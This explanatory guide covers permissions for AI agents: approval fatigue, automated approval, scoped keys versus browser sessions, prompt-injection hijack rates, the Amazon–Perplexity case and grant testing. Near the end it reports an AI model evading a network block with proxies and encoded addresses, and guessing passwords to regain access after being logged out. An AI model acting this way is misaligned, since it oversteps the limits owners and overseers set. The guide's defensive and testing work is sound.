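Phone makers faced the same problem earlier. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain that granting permissions at installation assumes an app's needs are known in advance. Phone makers have largely settled on asking when an app first needs something, such as the user's location. That works when an app needs only a few permissions, but an agent may need many for a single task. Granting permissions automatically avoids the interruptions but gives users less control. Michael and Roesner cite *How to ask for permission* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) for this trade-off.

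Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who judges every request correctly will approve 99 percent of them. To measure attention, a researcher has to know how many of the harmful requests users refused. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they consider plans more carefully. But users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

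Anthropic then measured attention directly through a research vendor, which gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making a case for automated approval, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful. But low stakes alone wouldn't explain why the rate fell during sessions.

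Yan tested everyday tasks in August 2026. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The remaining participants first chose a rule for each of four categories of action: "allow", "ask" or "never".

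| | Asked about every action | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The participants approved the seven unrequested actions 46 percent of the time. Better detection couldn't have improved that result, because the reviewing model had already sent them all seven. But not every approval was a mistake. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

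People refused far more often in this study than in Anthropic's. They read plain descriptions rather than computer commands and made only 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants were frequently reminded to look for them. Real users may go weeks without a bad request.

### Five bad requests

Even a careful person is unlikely to catch every bad request. If someone catches each one with probability 0.8, independently, the chance of catching five out of five is:

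```text
0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33
```

There is a two-in-three chance that at least one of the five gets through. At the 13.6 percent catch rate in Anthropic's study, the chance of catching all five is about 1 in 21,000.

Real decisions aren't independent. A tired person may miss several suspicious requests in a row. Someone who catches the first may stop the agent before it makes the other four. Stopping the task after one suspicious request is therefore much safer than refusing that request and letting the agent continue.

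### Ask less often

The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to make most approval requests unnecessary. An agent whose token covers only the issues of one repository doesn't need to ask before reading them. OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user.

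A sandbox suits code better than websites. The agent can edit a copy of a program and show the result, but it can't practise buying a coffee maker in a real shop.

Users can also write standing rules, but participants in Yan's study set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they approved more than the other groups did. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment.

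People who do commit to a rule may make it too broad. Anthropic found that nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and that many of these rules allowed almost any command. A rule can also suit one case but not the next. Yan describes this problem in tests, on simulated users, of a University of Washington assistant that turned a single decision into a broader rule.

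### Approve a plan once

When an agent presents a plan, the user makes one decision instead of many small ones, and people seem to take that one more seriously. In the older version of the Claude in Chrome panel, the plan lists the websites the agent will use and describes its approach. After the user approves the plan, the agent works within it and asks again only before using other sites or taking certain sensitive actions, according to Anthropic.

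The user has to approve the plan before the agent has read anything. In Task A, the plan can say "reply to issue 12" but can't contain the reply. In Task B, it can name the shop and the $50 limit but not the final price. A hijacked agent could therefore do harm while appearing to follow the plan. Asking the user to approve the finished comment or order as well would let them check these details, but would interrupt them twice instead of once.

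### Predict the user's answer

In a 2026 paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu and colleagues had a model learn from a user's earlier answers. They asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share, in areas such as health, travel and finance. Participants could answer yes or no, either permanently or just for that occasion. Some questions included data that the task didn't need.

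The prediction combines two methods:

1. Collaborative filtering, a technique from recommendation systems, compares the user with people who gave similar answers and predicts whether they would share this item.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the user's earlier decisions, some personal details such as age and attitude to privacy, and the most confident predictions from the first method.
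3. The language model answers "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score. Below a chosen score, the assistant can leave the decision to the user.

The researchers used only permanent answers in the tests, a total of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. The combined method predicted 85.1 percent correctly. With a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but the assistant decided only 25.9 percent of requests. Accuracy was 66.9 percent with no earlier answers from the user and 77.7 percent with answers about one to four tasks.

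Users allowed sharing in about 69 percent of the decisions, so an assistant that always allowed it would have been right that often. The method's advantage is that it also predicts refusals, though it wrongly allowed 15.2 percent of the requests that users had refused. It did worst for people whose answers varied, and for one of them it was right only 49 percent of the time.

Accurately predicting a user's decisions can also reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time. The study was about access to data, and a person's willingness to share a travel date is weak evidence of whether they would approve a particular comment or order.

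### Let a model approve

Automated approval checks whether an action is safe and within the user's request, without trying to predict the user's answer. Claude Code's auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. Anthropic explains that harmless operations such as reading files go ahead at once. For riskier ones, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and pages it has read. This keeps an attacker's text from reaching the model directly and the agent's explanations from influencing the decision. A quick check clears most actions, and the model examines the rest in more detail. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

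In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. An outside company made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that automated approval prevents prompt injection, because Anthropic reports that only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average against its latest models without any approval checks.

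In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised, auto mode allowed 17 percent of the actions. Anthropic found that the model had usually classed the action as dangerous but wrongly counted something the user said as approval. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

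Anthropic published all these figures. They concern coding, except for those on injection attempts, which included browser tasks. A model could probably detect that the comment in Task A links to an unfamiliar download, but it couldn't determine whether the maintainer intends to fix the bug on Friday.

### Require a tap the agent cannot produce

An agent that controls the user's browser may be able to click "Approve" itself. Vuppala suggests requiring something an agent can't supply, such as a passkey tap, for riskier actions. A passkey is a login credential that a phone or computer uses only after its owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. The service checks the resulting signature before it acts, so a click by the agent isn't enough.

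The tap proves that a person was present, but not that they read the request. Passkey prompts usually show the website but not the order, so the order details have to appear on a screen the agent can't alter, preferably on another device. For Task B, one tap on a phone that shows the product, address and total takes a few seconds. But an agent that answers twenty issues a day would need twenty taps, and its user could soon tap as automatically as they used to click.

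## Choosing a route and testing the grant

A repository owner who wants an agent to do Task A can choose from at least five grants. The agent can work in the owner's everyday browser, or in a separate profile that opens only GitHub. An extension like CELLMATE can check that profile's requests and allow only reading and one comment. The owner can instead create a GitHub token limited to one repository's issues, and can add a program that holds each comment until the owner approves it.

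### Five grants for one comment

| Grant | What the agent can still do | What a hijacker could do | Who enforces the limit | How to revoke access | Do logs separate the agent from the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full browser session | Anything the owner can do on any logged-in site | Read mail, reset passwords, spend money, delete the repository | Each site, but only the owner's own limits | End the session on every site | No |
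| Session limited to GitHub | Anything the owner can do on GitHub | Copy private code into a public issue, create an access token, delete the repository | The browser limits the sites | End the GitHub session | No |
| Session with request-level rules | Read one repository's issues and post one comment | Post one harmful comment, or do more if the rules miss a request | The browser extension | End the GitHub session | Only in the extension's log, if it keeps one |
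| Scoped key | Read and change issues and comments in one repository; read public repositories | Post, edit or delete any number of comments there | GitHub | Delete the token | Only if the agent has its own account or app |
| Scoped key with approval | Read as above, but post only what the owner approves | Get a bad comment approved; with a stolen key, change any issue | GitHub limits the key, and the agent's program holds the comment | Delete the token | In the program's approval record, but not under the owner's name on GitHub |

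Which grant is safer depends on the threat. Request-level rules restrict a hijacked agent more than the scoped key does, but they don't limit someone who steals the session cookie. That person gets access to the owner's whole account, while someone who steals the key gets access only to the issues of one repository.

Browser sessions and scoped tokens also differ more in revocation than the table shows. A hijacker in the owner's session can create an access token or invite a collaborator, and both remain after the session ends, so the owner has to check for them after any hijack. A token that covers only issues can't be used to do either, so deleting it ends the hijacker's access, although the owner may still have to repair damage to the issues.

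For a single comment, the scoped key with approval is the best of the five. The owner reads a few lines of text before approving, and GitHub enforces the key's limits. If the agent answers twenty issues a day, the owner may start approving comments out of habit, so they might instead let the program post one comment per issue and check a sample afterwards.

### Chance of hijack times harm within reach

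A rough way to compare grants is to multiply two numbers:

```text
expected loss = chance of hijack × harm within reach
```

The chance of hijack is the probability that an attacker takes control of the agent at least once while the grant lasts. It depends on the model, its safeguards and how much text from strangers the agent reads, so a more resistant model reduces it. The harm within reach is the blast radius measured in money or hours of repair, and a narrower grant reduces it.

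### Current hijack rates

Developers publish some hijack rates in system cards, reports on how a new model was tested. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a browser test with 129 scenarios, each containing an injected instruction that the agent was certain to encounter. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. Anthropic ran the models in its Claude Cowork product, once without safeguards and once in auto mode, its strongest setting.

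The card also reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security firm, built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools, chosen because they worked against several models. Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards but tested competing models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

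PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells AI security, uses longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its attacks are meant to cause harms such as data theft or ransomware.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, no safeguards | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 per scenario | 0.93% of attempts, in 9 of 129 scenarios |
| Browser, no safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | 3.7% of attempts, in 11 of 129 scenarios |
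| Browser, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 per scenario | 31.5% of attempts, in 81 of 129 scenarios |
| Browser, auto mode | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | None |
| Gray Swan, mixed tools | Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, mixed tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| Office tasks | Gemini 4 Argon | k = 5 | 4.3% |
| Office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | k = 5 | 7.6% |
| Office tasks | Claude Opus 5 | k = 5 | 10.0% |

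Only the Claude browser results concern browser agents specifically, and they are for models with extended thinking switched on. The office results have margins of error of about 3 to 4 percentage points either way, so they don't establish that GPT-6 Astra resists attacks better than Claude Opus 5.

Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, 3/*n* is a rough upper limit on its true rate, with 95 percent confidence. The ten attempts on each scenario aren't independent, so *n* here is the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, and the limit is about 2.3 percent rather than 0.23 percent. It applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

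### A worked example

Suppose an agent without extra safeguards answers issues for a year, and the owner makes these assumptions:

- It reads 20 issues a day for 250 days, or 5,000 issues.
- One issue in a thousand contains an injected instruction, which makes five attacks.
- Each attack succeeds 3.7 percent of the time, independently of the others.
- A hijack costs $50,000 if the agent has the full browser session, and $2,000 if it has the token for issues.

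```text
chance of at least one hijack = 1 − 0.963^5 = 0.172

full browser session:  0.172 × $50,000 = about $8,600
scoped key:            0.172 × $2,000  = about $340
```

If the owner also reads every comment and catches four out of five bad ones, the chance falls to 3.6 percent and the expected loss with the key falls to about $73. The testers in Anthropic's approval study refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the owner is only that attentive, the expected loss is about $300, so approval helps very little.

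All these inputs are guesses except the success rate, which comes from a different task. But the loss from the browser session is 25 times the loss from the key at any success rate, because the rate multiplies both. With Opus 4.8's 31.5 percent, the losses would be about $42,500 and $1,700. The ratio is therefore more reliable than either dollar figure. If anything, it understates the browser's relative risk, since a browser agent may also encounter injected text in advertisements and on other sites.

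An average can also mislead someone who can't afford the worst case. With the full session, the owner would probably lose nothing that year, but might lose $50,000. The estimate also leaves out mistakes the agent makes without an attacker. Those need a second calculation that replaces the chance of hijack with the chance of a serious mistake and keeps the same limits on what the agent can reach.

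### Why a test's rate doesn't carry over to an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure and keeps whatever works, so the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to how often such an attacker eventually succeeds. In Anthropic's coding tests, 0.56 percent of individual attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th.

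The owner also cannot calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one alone. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 3.1 percent of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 20 percent. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts on a hard one add little, but a real attacker can look for the easy ones.

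Another weakness of fixed collections of attacks, which Anthropic acknowledges in the card, is that a model can do well against them and remain vulnerable to new attacks. Wang and colleagues' injected instructions usually worked better after a language model had rewritten them repeatedly. Anthropic's browser test also adapts its attacks, but it allows only ten attempts, and an attacker whose text could work against every user of a popular agent has reason to make many more.

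Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic notes that its testers optimise their attacks against the test scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. The owner of a small repository may never face an attacker as determined as those testers. It is sensible to estimate the risk using several rates, including a pessimistic one, and check whether the choice of grant changes.

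### When the browser is the better route

A key is useful only if the service offers one that covers the task. Many shops give customers no API for placing orders, and other services have an API that lacks a function the website has. In those cases, the choice is between using a browser agent and doing the work by hand.

When both routes exist, the API will probably succeed more often and cost less because it takes fewer steps. An agent can complete Task A with one request that reads the issue and another that posts the comment. In a browser it has to open the page, scroll, find the text box, type, click and check the result, and the model needs a new capture of the page after each step. If each step independently succeeds 98 percent of the time, a two-step task succeeds 96 percent of the time and a ten-step task 82 percent. The model also has to process ten captures instead of two short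 replies. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, which improves the success rate but adds steps and raises the cost.

Hijack rates don't help with this part of the choice, because an agent that refused every task would never be hijacked. The owner can give both agents the same twenty issues in a test repository and record how many each answers correctly, how long it takes and what the model usage costs. Twenty issues will reveal only a large difference, because an agent that answers 18 correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 70 to 97 percent.

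An agent can also use both routes. For Task A, it could follow links from the issue in a logged-out browser and post its reply with the scoped key. This lets it read documentation or error logs on other sites without holding a session cookie for any of them, though an instruction injected into those pages could still affect the reply.

For Task B at an ordinary shop, a browser agent with a single-use $50 card is often the practical choice.

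### Whether the site agrees

When a service issues a key, it agrees to let a program use the account within the key's limits. A browser agent may have the user's permission but not the service's. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns this problem. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity's assistant, Comet, of covertly entering private customer accounts, and Perplexity of ignoring requests to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking.

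The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on August 4. The decision depended on how Comet works, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The browser runs on the user's computer and requests Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon. The judges concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is only a tool.

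The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), a law firm's analysis, advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents use. A court might therefore treat an agent differently if its browser runs on the vendor's computers, as Operator's did.

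The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on its contract with customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse later that month and showed users a notice that an unauthorised agent violates its Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon also filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

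That complaint has survived in part. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 the judge had removed some claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case continues, and Amazon's loss in August doesn't give other agents a general right to use its site.

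A grant for Task B can therefore pass every technical test and still break a contract the user accepted. The shop might block the agent before it finishes, or act against the user's account. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could bring claims against users. In his view, if sites can forbid agents by contract, people may unknowingly incur liability during ordinary activities, but if they can't, the law disregards a clear refusal by the company that runs the servers.

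Before granting access, the user should check the site's terms for a rule on automated tools. An API, or a set of WebMCP tools like those on Shopify shops, is better evidence that the site consents to automated use than the fact that the agent can log in.

### Whether browser agents are ready

Kohlbrenner, one of the researchers who tested seven agentic browsers, thinks people should wait. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," he said in the University of Washington's announcement of the study. He advises even experienced users not to trust an agent with a browser that holds their email or bank credentials. The researchers know of no clear way to fix the problems while keeping what the browsers can do. Firefox's agent carried the least risk and also did the least. (Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the browsers tested, paid for part of the research.)

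Vendors argue that no single defence has to be perfect if an attack must get past several. In Anthropic's auto mode, one check looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. If each check missed 5 percent of attacks and the misses were unrelated, one attack in 400 would get past both. An attacker who can write text that deceives both checks would succeed much more often.

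The best evidence for the vendors' case comes from Anthropic's less resistant models, where safeguards evidently stopped many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, and auto mode reduced that to 0.08 percent, or one success in 1,290. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7 percent to zero. Safeguards have also improved with time. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test, with 100 attempts per environment, the original safeguards on its browser extension reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while newer ones reduced it to 1.4 percent.

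The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about Opus 5's zero result, though its headline says only "may". The result comes from the company that sells the product, and it doesn't apply to other vendors' agents. The Washington evidence is also dated, since OpenAI has closed the one browser on which the researchers completed an attack.

The Washington researchers studied what an agent can reach, while Anthropic studied how often an attacker takes control. A low hijack rate makes wide access less dangerous but doesn't narrow it. Layered defences seem good enough today for a separate profile with one login and little money in the account. Kohlbrenner's advice is still the better guide for an everyday browser signed in to the user's email, because one successful attack could open many other accounts.

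### How to test the grant

The owner should test a grant before relying on it, using a spare account and a repository that contains nothing valuable. Google restores its simulated websites to the same state before each run so that changes from one test don't affect the next. An owner can do the same by recreating the test repository before each test.

**Attempt forbidden actions with the agent's own credentials.** The owner's credentials would test the wrong rights. The requests should come from a person or a simple script, because a model that politely declines to delete a repository proves nothing about whether GitHub would have stopped it. For the Task A token, the requests could include:

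```text
GET     /repos/OWNER/PRIVATE-TEST/issues           must fail
PUT     /repos/OWNER/ISSUE-TEST/contents/new.txt   must fail
DELETE  /repos/OWNER/ISSUE-TEST                    must fail
POST    /repos/OWNER/ISSUE-TEST/issues/1/comments  must succeed
```

The first repository must be a private one that the token doesn't cover. The test includes a request that must succeed because, with an expired or mistyped token, all the others would fail and the grant would look safe. To test a browser grant, a person can open the agent's profile, try the same actions by hand, and try to visit a site that isn't on the list.

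The tester should then give the agent a task it can't finish within the rules. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model had fetched a web page with a command-line tool despite clear instructions not to. In other cases it tried to get past a network block with mirror sites, proxies and differently encoded addresses. Such attempts made up less than 0.01 percent of the model's monitored responses, but they happened without an attacker. A restriction that depends on the agent choosing the expected tool will fail this test.

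The tester can try the permitted actions in harmful ways to see what the grant allows even when every rule works. In Task A, the tester can have the agent post a suspicious link, post the same comment fifty times, or repeat a made-up secret from another page. In Task B, the tester can try two $49 orders, a different delivery address, and a total that rises after approval.

This part of the test should also include injected instructions. Google puts them in visible text, images, the hidden labels that screen readers use, and the results of WebMCP tools. The tester should rewrite an instruction each time it fails and record the number of attempts, because a result of "no successful attacks" means little without that number.

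**The tester should revoke access and time how long it takes to end.** A script can use the token to read an issue every second while the owner deletes the token, then record when GitHub first rejects a request. For a browser session, the tester should save a copy of the session cookie before logging out. If the copy still works, logging out only cleared the cookie from the browser, and a thief with a copy would still have access. The tester should also reopen old agent sessions, since Michael and Roesner found one in Claude Cowork that kept its permission.

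An agent's actions after it loses access are worth watching. During an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. An agent that loses access should stop and report it, and the owner should stop the program as well as revoke the key.

Someone who didn't run these tests should read the logs from all of them and try to identify which actions were the agent's. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* sets the standard that logs attribute every action unambiguously to an agent or a person. An agent that takes over a user's role can't meet that standard. If the reader has to guess, the agent needs its own account, or at least a separate record kept by its program.

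To find rights the agent doesn't need, the owner can remove one permission or site at a time, repeat the normal task, and restore the access only if the task fails. AWS warns that an annual review, which many companies use for employees, is too slow for agents because their permissions can change whenever somebody adds a tool or rewrites a prompt. Rights intended for a future feature can be granted once the feature exists. The owner should repeat the forbidden requests after the last removal and whenever the model, the agent's tools or the website changes.
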